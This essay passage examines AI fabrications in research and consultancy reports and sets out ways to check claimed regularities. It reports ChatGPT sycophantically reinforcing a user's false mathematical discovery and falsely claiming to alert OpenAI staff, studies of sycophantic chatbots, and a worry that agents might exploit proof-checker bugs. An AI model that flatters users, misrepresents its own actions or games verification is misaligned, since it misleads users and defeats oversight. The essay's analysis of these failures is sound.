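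Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a second audit, which covered only biomedical papers. It found that one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Both audits found that the rate of fabricated references rose steeply, but their estimates of the rate differ widely. According to 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese interview with Topaz, the second audit found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample average 51 references, so their rate of 0.27% implies about 1,400 per 10,000 papers, roughly 24 times as many. One reason for the gap is that Topaz's team left out references without a PubMed identifier, the number a standard index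 assigns to biomedical papers. According to Practical Neurology, the team also estimated how often its detections were right, but not how many fabrications it missed. The larger figure could be too high, because it includes the effect of anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022.

### Which papers carry them

Most of the affected papers contain only a few suspect references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think authors accept a chatbot's list of suggested references, most of them real, without checking every one.

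Fabricated references are more common in papers by small teams and in papers whose wording resembles AI-written text. The last authors of affected papers, often the senior ones, had published less before 2023 than the last authors of similar papers (62% less on arXiv and 27% less in PubMed Central). Fabricated references that name real researchers tend to name prominent ones, which makes the references look more credible.

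Expertise in AI only partly protects people from passing on fabricated references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with nonexistent references at three leading conferences on computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. Topaz, who researches medical AI, began the audit after a chatbot inserted a nonexistent reference into a commentary. Topaz had checked the references and missed it, but a journal editor noticed.

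Most fabricated references get past the people who might stop them. arXiv's moderators reject manuscripts with fabricated references disproportionately often, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of such references still get through. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had suspect references and were later published in journals, and 85% of those references remained in the published versions. In Topaz's audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted. The rate of fabricated references in the audit was about 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and doctors' guidelines rely heavily on reviews.

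A finding may be real even if the reference cited for it doesn't exist. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. The Chinese news article *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the output. If the identifiers were correct, real papers may have supported the claims, but readers had no way to find them.

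### Why fabricated constants are harder to count

Fabricated numbers are harder to detect than fabricated titles, because large databases list most existing titles but no database lists the correct values of social constants. If a paper states that a 1% fall in output raises unemployment by 0.4 points, a checker has to work out which country, period and method the number refers to, with no source to start from if the paper doesn't cite one. If the paper does cite a source and the value there is different, the difference might come from rounding, a later revision or an ordinary mistake.

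Zhao and colleagues think it is more common for authors to cite real works for claims those works don't make, but they note that reliable ways to detect this are still being developed. Nobody appears to have estimated how many fabricated constants are in the literature, so the counts of nonexistent references can't be treated as a rate of false findings.

The closest check of claims as well as references covers a single consultancy report, KPMG's October 2025 study of how companies use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, checked the report's 45 references in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Five were accurate, 28 were garbled versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether 33 of the sources supported the claims attached to them. Twelve did, seven did in part, and 14 did not.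 One source used the word "agents" for human employees at a Dutch telecoms company, not for AI systems.

One of the five accurate references fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones that GPTZero could judge. The sample is too small to show that accurate references support their claims less often, but a tool that only checks whether sources exist would have missed false claims and flagged true ones.

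### Reports that firms withdrew or corrected

Organisations named in KPMG's report confirmed some of its errors. According to the Financial Times' *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the bank UBS called the claims about its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called a claim about its agents "not accurate". KPMG removed the report from its websites and said it was investigating.

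Three earlier cases involved other large consultancies:

- Deloitte Australia agreed to a partial refund for a report on the welfare system that had cost about $290,000. Fortune (2025) reports that it contained references to nonexistent papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment. According to the government department that published it, Deloitte reviewed the report and confirmed that some references were wrong. The revised version disclosed the use of generative AI.
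- Deloitte Canada corrected a health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, in which invented papers supported conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The firm told Fortune that it stood by its recommendations and that the corrections did not affect the findings.
- EY Canada withdrew a study of fraud in loyalty schemes in May 2026. According to BIIA, a trade body for business-information companies, the study cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. It also gave $200 billion both as the size of the loyalty market and as the value of unclaimed points. EY said the study was not part of any client's work.

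Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* reports that GPTZero found problems with 16 of the EY study's 27 sources. These cases don't show how common such problems are. GPTZero found the EY and KPMG reports through an automated search for suspicious references, and nobody has checked a random sample of consultancy reports.

Deloitte Canada's reply raises a more general problem. When a conclusion stays the same after its supporting papers turn out not to exist, readers can't tell from a corrected reference list whether other evidence supports the conclusion or the writers had reached it before they looked for references.

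### Why exact and fluent answers persuade

People tend to read an exact number as a sign that somebody measured it. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people had more confidence in an estimate expressed in finer units. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was following the normal rules of cooperative conversation, such as not claiming more than one knows.

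Knowledge of the subject also weakens the effect. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) reports five negotiation experiments with 1,320 experts and amateurs. The more precise an opening price was, the more strongly it pulled amateurs' counteroffers towards it. Precision drew experts' counteroffers closer only up to a point, after which they took it as a sign of incompetence. Similarly, the precision of a positivity ratio of 2.9013 may make a psychologist suspicious even though it impresses other readers.

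These experiments involved prices and estimates from people. Precision is a reasonable clue when a person gives the figure, because exact figures usually take work to obtain. A language model can add decimal places without extra work, so the clue loses most of its value, but readers may still rely on it.

People also overestimate how often chatbots are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers to test questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People's estimates were too high when they read the explanations models normally give. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate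 and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Models' usual wording, like the ranges they state for estimates, therefore leaves out some of their uncertainty.

A chatbot that agrees with its user can be especially hard to doubt. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning repair two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a chatbot that corrected mistaken ideas. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions from another model that had the solutions. They differed only in that the first was instructed to be sycophantic.

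With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. Yet 71% of the students noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and they rated them equally helpful and reliable.

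The trial probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary chatbots. Bo and colleagues designed the two chatbots to differ as much as possible when a student was mistaken, and an ordinary chatbot would not have notes based on the solutions. The students also had only 10 to 15 minutes for each program and no other help. These conditions don't as easily explain why most students noticed nothing. People's satisfaction with a chatbot may therefore reveal little about whether it corrected them.

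### A user persuaded of a new mathematical law

The best-documented case of someone coming to believe in a fabricated regularity is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no training in advanced mathematics. Milton (2026) reconstructs it in *Man vs. Machine* from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, which began on May 6, 2025, with a question about pi. Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT's replies were comparing the idea to the thinking of advanced physicists.

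ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics" and generated code that supposedly tested it. Two days in, its replies called the theory worth patenting, and later ones claimed that it had broken modern encryption. Brooks repeatedly asked whether the idea was real or he was delusional, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. On May 15, at ChatGPT's urging, he began warning security agencies and cryptographers, almost none of whom replied.

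Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, it said he would be a genius of almost unprecedented ability if the theory were viable. On May 24 he described the situation more neutrally, as a hypothetical, and asked how likely such a discovery was to be wrong. Gemini replied that the chance of it being real was close to 0%. After he passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, ChatGPT admitted that the discovery was false.

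In an extract on Longreads, reporters from The New York Times explain that Gemini could recognise the delusion because it received the whole story in one message instead of building it up over many. But the first consultation also seems to have begun without ChatGPT's history, and if so, this can't be the full explanation. Brooks thought that his earlier prompts had been leading. This fits the evidence that models accepted popular myths more often when users said they believed them.

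Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran the company's safety tools on a stretch of more than 200 messages from the conversation. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks without reservation in 86% of its messages and flattered him as unique in 91%. Adler also noticed that ChatGPT had claimed to be reporting the conversation to OpenAI staff, which OpenAI confirmed it could not do. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to distress.

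Other people have had similar experiences, but nobody knows how common they are. By January 2026, more than 200 people had joined a support group that Brooks helps to run. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 16% of their messages showed delusional thinking, and 21% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. These are percentages of messages, from people selected because they reported harm, so they don't show what share of users come to believe in a false discovery. The size of the support group doesn't show that either.

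### The same chatbot under different conditions

Whether a chatbot encourages such beliefs depends on its version and on whether people use it through the ordinary chat interface or the API, which lets other software use a model. In a Princeton audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), researchers tested both routes in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o, the model at issue in Brooks's lawsuit, and with ChatGPT-5. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded the conversations.

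In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o did and was less likely to reinforce and escalate delusions. It was also better at referring people to outside help, but still rarely challenged users' beliefs. The improvement suggests that developers have considerable control over this behaviour.

Results from the API and the chat interface differed greatly. When the researchers retested the same API model two months later, its behaviour had reversed. Researchers usually test models through the API because they can automate it, so a published score may not apply to the product people use, or may apply for only a few weeks.

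The audit's 56 conversations span different models, interfaces and dates, so each comparison rests on few examples. GPT-5 graded the conversations, including its own. The audit measures what the chatbots wrote, not whether anyone believed it, so it can't provide the missing figure for how often cases like Brooks's occur.

### Whether fabrications return to the models

Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn today's fabricated references, because developers often train models on the open collections of papers where these references appear. They did not test this. Their evidence covers only the earlier steps, in which fabricated references enter papers, survive peer review and then appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists.

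A model rarely memorises a detail it has seen once, so a reference that appears in a single paper probably has little effect on it. A claim that many texts copy is a greater risk. The positivity ratio spread through hundreds of papers and dozens of popular books before chatbots existed, and a fabricated constant from a respected source could presumably spread the same way.

The best-known experiments on training models with AI-written text don't show how far one false claim would spread. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each new model on text from the one before, and the output gradually lost variety and then became nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that adding the generated text to the original data instead of replacing that data could prevent the decline. Researchers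 could measure the spread of false claims by collecting fabrications that first appeared in 2025 and asking models trained before and after that year about them, with web access turned off. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Chatbots can also find fabrications through web search and repeat them, and at least one case has been reported. The KPMG report stated that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, but according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, KPMG's own survey from the same month put the figure at 71%. Nobody has shown where the 55% came from, and AI may not have produced it. Going Concern, an accounting news site, quotes GPTZero's finding that news articles repeated the number. City AM also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini have cited the report's claims. A chatbot can cite a page as soon as it is online, without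 any new training. Removing the page may stop chatbots from finding it, but the articles that repeated its claims remain.

Copying also makes fabrications harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. An invented reference that enough authors copy will therefore pass, so the method is most likely to miss the fabrications that have spread furthest.

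## The case for relying on outside checks, and how to check a claimed regularity

An invented reference gets past authors, reviewers and editors when nobody looks it up. People who hold the third view of AI's reliability therefore care more about how people check a model's answers before relying on them than about whether the model can tell true claims from false ones.

The philosopher Charles Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, accepts that models which generate complex outputs will always make some plausible errors, but argues that a scientific workflow can limit the damage even when nobody understands how the model works. The dangerous errors, which Rathkopf calls corrosive hallucinations, meet two conditions:

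- the error changes a conclusion or a decision, and is not a deliberate simplification;
- nobody has a method for identifying the conditions that make it more likely.

An error that users can anticipate is much less harmful, because they can avoid relying on the model there or look more closely. Rathkopf's main example is AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. It can invent a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. During training, its developers penalised structures that break known physics, for example by putting atoms too close together. The model also gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which it learned to estimate from experimentally determined structures. Parts with high scores have matched later experiments well, so biologists can use them and treat the rest with caution. GenCast, a weather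 model, produces many forecasts from different random seeds, and the spread between them has closely matched the size of its errors.

The philosopher Eamon Duede has argued that AI only suggests hypotheses, and that later testing justifies them. Rathkopf replies that people reasonably act on some outputs before anyone has tested them, as skiers do when they plan a day around a GenCast forecast. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because people's trust in AlphaFold's confidence scores comes from experiments that have confirmed those scores.

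Rathkopf takes no position on whether general-purpose models could become reliable in this way. A chatbot that answers questions about societies lacks most of what makes AlphaFold usable. Social science has no constraint that rules out many wrong answers in advance, as the minimum distance between atoms does for protein structures, and a chatbot's confidence is informative on some kinds of question and almost useless on others. Its errors are partly predictable, though. They are more likely in exact constants, in figures that few sources state, and in answers to questions that reveal what the user hopes to hear, so these are the things to check first.

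### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematics, which Rathkopf leaves aside, has a much stronger outside check. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer.

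A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people reported the same result.
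3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several separately written programs accept the proof. Two of those programs come with formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The number of programs matters because any one of them could have a bug. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two verified checkers, had not seen an agent do this without being asked.

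None of these checks required anyone to trust Claude or even to understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reran the main checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. At the time, Rubinstein was still trying to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language, in a 265-page draft that left the central inequality unproved.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all three numbers be zero. The post also reports that, of 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did.

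Social science has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, because regularities about societies depend on what people do and don't follow from axioms. Lean could have confirmed the arithmetic behind the positivity ratio, but not the assumption that the formula applies to emotions. Social scientists also lack an agreed library of definitions, so two teams can test "flourishing" or "mass protest" and mean different things. The closest substitute for a proof checker is new data, which can make a claim more or less probable but can't prove it.

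### Six steps for checking a claim

Suppose a chatbot states that output per person falls by a third once a team has more than nine members. This claim and all the figures given for it are invented, but the same steps would apply to a real claim.

1. Find the original source. Follow the references back to whoever collected the data, and make sure that the paper exists and contains the number. If the trail ends in an anecdote, as it does for the 21-day habit, there is no evidence to check and the constant should go. Here, the trail leads to a study of 60 teams of programmers at one company.
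2. Read the population and the range. The teams had between 3 and 14 members, and only ten had more than nine. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about hospital wards or about teams of 40.
3. Recover the uncertainty. The paper reports a drop of 33% with a standard error of 14 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the drop could be anywhere from 6% to 60%.
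4. Compare rival formulas. A steady decline with team size would also make large teams look worse. The two accounts differ near the supposed threshold, where a sudden drop predicts a large gap between teams of nine and teams of ten, and little difference between teams of ten and fourteen. If both fit the data, keep the direction and discard the threshold.
5. Test the claim on new data. Before looking at the data, write down the formula, the constant, the range where it should hold and the result that would count as a failure.
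6. Ask a fresh model session, without revealing the hoped-for answer. Use a model that has not seen the earlier conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off. Present the claim as somebody else's, and ask for the strongest objections and for earlier work on the question.

The fifth step is worth doing only with enough data. If output per person varies between teams with a standard deviation of 40% of the average, about 24 teams on each side of the line give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a third. Detecting a drop half as large with the same probability takes about 94 teams on each side. Published effects are usually overestimates, so planning for the smaller drop is safer.

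People who believe they have made a discovery with a chatbot's help have the most reason to use a fresh session. They should decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, because an unwelcome answer is easy to dismiss. They should also avoid taking the objections back to the first chatbot, which may well explain them away. Allan Brooks, a recruiter whom ChatGPT persuaded that he had found a new mathematical theory, got a blunt answer from Gemini only after he described the theory neutrally.

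If the claim survives the objections, the next step is to find something it predicts that existing theories don't. A theory that fits every possible result can't be tested. Most new scientific ideas are wrong, including those of experienced scientists, so the claim should face a test it would fail if it were false.

A second model's approval is worth much less than its objections. Models learn from much the same texts, so they can share an error, and two chatbots that both give 21 days as the time needed to form a habit are not two independent sources. An objection can be checked on its merits, whoever or whatever raised it. Asking a second model costs almost nothing, so it makes sense to do it before spending money on new data.

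### Testing a claimed power law

For one common family of regularities, statisticians have turned the comparison of rival formulas into a standard test. A quantity follows a power law if its probability falls in proportion to a fixed power of its size:

probability of size x = constant × x^(−α)

Researchers have claimed power laws for the populations of cities, the intensities of earthquakes and the sizes of power outages. The exponent α is usually between 2 and 3. When α is 2.5, about 35% of the cases above any given size are more than twice that size. Very large cases are therefore far more common than under a bell curve, so the claim matters to insurers and engineers.

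A power law appears as a straight line on a chart where both axes are logarithmic. For more than a century, researchers have plotted their data this way, seen a roughly straight line, and read the exponent from its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested this method on 10,000 values generated from a true power law with an exponent of 2.5. A line fitted to an ordinary histogram gave 1.39. That exponent implies that 41% of values are at least ten times the minimum, when the true share is about 3%. Fitting the line to cumulative counts worked much better on these data, but a good estimate of the exponent still doesn't show that the data follow a power law.

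Their test has three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent and the size above which the law applies, since few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. For n cases above a minimum size m, the best estimate of a continuous quantity's exponent is α = 1 + n ÷ (sum of ln(x ÷ m) over those cases). On the simulated data this gave 2.50.
2. Check the fit. A computer generates many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and measures how far each one strays from its own best fit. The p-value is the share that stray further than the real data do. If it is above 0.1 the power law remains plausible, and otherwise the test rejects it.
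3. Compare the power law with rivals such as the log-normal distribution, which can look almost straight on the same chart. A likelihood ratio shows which formula makes the data more probable, and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

In the second step, a high p-value favours the claim, which is the reverse of the usual practice, but it can also mean that there are too few data to reject anything. The standard error of the exponent is roughly (α − 1) ÷ √n, so an estimate of 2.5 from 100 cases has a 95% interval of about 2.2 to 2.8. Reporting the exponent as 2.51 would therefore be falsely precise.

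Clauset and colleagues applied the test to 24 datasets that people had thought followed power laws. The test ruled out a power law for some of them. For others, they say only that the data are consistent with a power law, because another formula might fit just as well. A chatbot that states "city sizes follow a power law" as a fact leaves out that qualification and the minimum size above which the law is claimed to hold.

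### What a pass is worth

A check can be wrong too, so how far to trust its result depends on how likely the claim was to be true beforehand. Suppose that one in ten claims is true, and that a check passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Both rates are conventional targets in study design. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 such claims.

| Result | True claims (of 100) | False claims (of 900) | Chance that such a claim is true |
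|---|---|---|---|
| No check yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One pass | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Two independent passes | 64 | 2.25 | 97% |
| One pass, then one failure | 16 | 42.75 | 27% |
| At least one pass in twenty tries | 100 | 577 | 15% |

A claim that passes one check still has roughly a one in three chance of being false. Passing a second makes it very likely to be true, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argued in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*. They also cite a survey in which only six of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases replicated consistently, though researchers had studied each link at least three times.

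The last row describes what happens when people try repeatedly and report only a success. Each false claim has a 5% chance of passing any one try but a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. If R is the odds that a claim is true before testing, β the chance that a true claim fails a try, α here the chance that a false one passes, and n the number of tries, then:

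chance that the claim is true = R(1 − β^n) ÷ [R(1 − β^n) + 1 − (1 − α)^n]

With R = 1/9, β = 0.2, α = 0.05 and n = 20, the chance that a claimed finding is true is 15%. Ioannidis had in mind many teams working on the same question, but one person with an AI agent can now run twenty analyses in an afternoon. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so that person's figure would be somewhere between 15% and the 64% for a single check.

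Selective reporting is the problem here, because the twenty tries together are excellent evidence. A true claim should pass about sixteen of them and a false one about one, so a reader who sees all the results can easily tell whether the claim is true.

The 97% depends on the two checks being independent. If both relied on the same flawed questionnaire, and half of the false claims that passed the first check also passed the second, two passes would give only 74%. The result also depends on the starting probability, which is usually a guess. For a claim with a 1% chance of being true, such as an exact constant for human behaviour that nobody has derived from data, one pass raises the chance to 14% and two independent passes raise it to 72%.

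In a reply subtitled "Problems in the Analysis", Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected to Ioannidis's use of this kind of model. They agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but argued that the model allows even the best studies to provide only modest evidence. The table here has a related weakness, because it counts a narrow pass and an overwhelming one alike. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) examines another assumption, that every hypothesis is either true or false. That assumption is hard to apply to constants. If losses hurt 1.7 times as much as equal gains please, it is unclear whether "about twice as much" is true, so the person running the check has to decide in advance how close is close enough.

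### How well AI helps with checking

If AI can do some of the checking, people can check more claims. The most encouraging evidence comes from reanalyzing existing data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and a dataset for each of 180 studies from SCORE. They had it write and run its own analysis five times for each study. It produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the published conclusion in 80% of these, but its estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in only 24%, and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did slightly better on effect sizes and about the same on conclusions.

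Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies. Claude agreed with the published conclusion in 95% of them, and the humans in 83%. Claude's effect size was within 0.05 of the published one in 40%, and the humans' in 28%. These results don't show that Claude is the better analyst, because its instructions tied it more closely to the published claim, while the humans could use whatever approach they thought best. Claude's estimates also had a correlation of 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with the human reanalyses.

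Agreement with published conclusions is also a poor measure of a checker. The original papers supported every claim tested, so a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. Researchers need papers with known mistakes to test whether a model catches them.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports a randomised trial that came closer to this. Researchers assigned 288 participants to 103 teams that worked alone, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let ChatGPT lead with minimal oversight.

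 The teams tried to reproduce published social science results and looked for coding errors.

| Teams | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 94% |
| Humans assisted by ChatGPT | 91% |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% |

The human-only teams also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted ones, so the assistant may have made people less thorough. The teams led by ChatGPT found fewer errors of every kind and took longer. Current models are much stronger than the versions in the trial, so the 37% is probably a lower bound on what AI can do alone. Better models may not close the gap between the assisted and human-only teams, though, because people may check a more capable assistant's work even less.

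Replication is harder to automate than reproduction because it requires finding or collecting new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 39 claims that human teams had already retested, 20 of which had replicated. The best agent, running on GPT-5, reached the same verdict as the humans on 30 of the 39, or 77%. Always answering "replicated" would have scored 51%. With so few claims, the 77% could be off by about 13 points either way.

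The agents received the new data and, in the main test, the human team's code, so they didn't have to predict these verdicts. A flawless analyst would have agreed with the humans almost every time. Some errors arose when an agent translated code into another programming language and changed the numbers without noticing. In a separate task, the agents searched the web for suitable new data for 19 of the studies. For 12 of these, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources the human team had used, but it found all of the team's sources for only three. These models are old too, but the results suggest AI helps most once somebody has assembled the data.

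### When a check costs more than the claim

A chatbot can produce a plausible law in seconds, while a proper test may take months. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, call the result a verification bottleneck. If AI reduces the effort of producing papers more than the effort of checking them, there will be more claims than anyone can evaluate. Researchers also have weak incentives to run replications, because everyone benefits from the results but those who do the work get less credit than they would for original research.

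Most claims don't need the full procedure. Suppose somebody has 100 claims to check, and collecting new data would take 200 hours per claim, or 20,000 hours in total. Looking for the original source takes ten minutes per claim and eliminates 60. Reading the sources for the remaining 40 takes an hour each and eliminates 20 more. Comparing rival formulas takes five hours per claim and leaves ten that need new data. The total is about 2,160 hours, a saving of almost 90%. These numbers are invented, but this order would save time whenever the early steps are quick and eliminate many claims.

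Automation reduces some of the money and labor that checking requires. Holtdirk and colleagues capped each run at $5, so five runs on each of the 180 studies could cost at most $4,500. The human reanalysis of 100 studies took 507 analysts and several years. In mathematics, checking has become even faster. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent program checked the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

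Automated checks can also create problems. Kubota and colleagues built a prototype that writes code from a paper's description, compares the output with the published tables, and revises the code until the two match closely enough or it runs out of attempts. A failure can expose a step missing from the paper. A match after many revisions is weaker evidence, because the program revised the code to fit the published results. Holtdirk and colleagues warn that authors may start to write papers that pass automated screening without making the analysis sounder.

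Automation does little to reduce the cost of collecting new data on people, and for some regularities no amount of money can produce the data. For example, researchers can't create more revolutions to test a threshold for protests, so they can only record the prediction and wait for more to occur.

Readers don't have to wait, though, because they can use part of a claim without accepting all of it. A manager can keep teams small without believing that anything special happens at the tenth member. The direction of an effect is usually easier to check than the exact number in the claim, and many decisions depend only on the direction. When a decision depends on the number, whoever wants others to act on it should be responsible for checking it.
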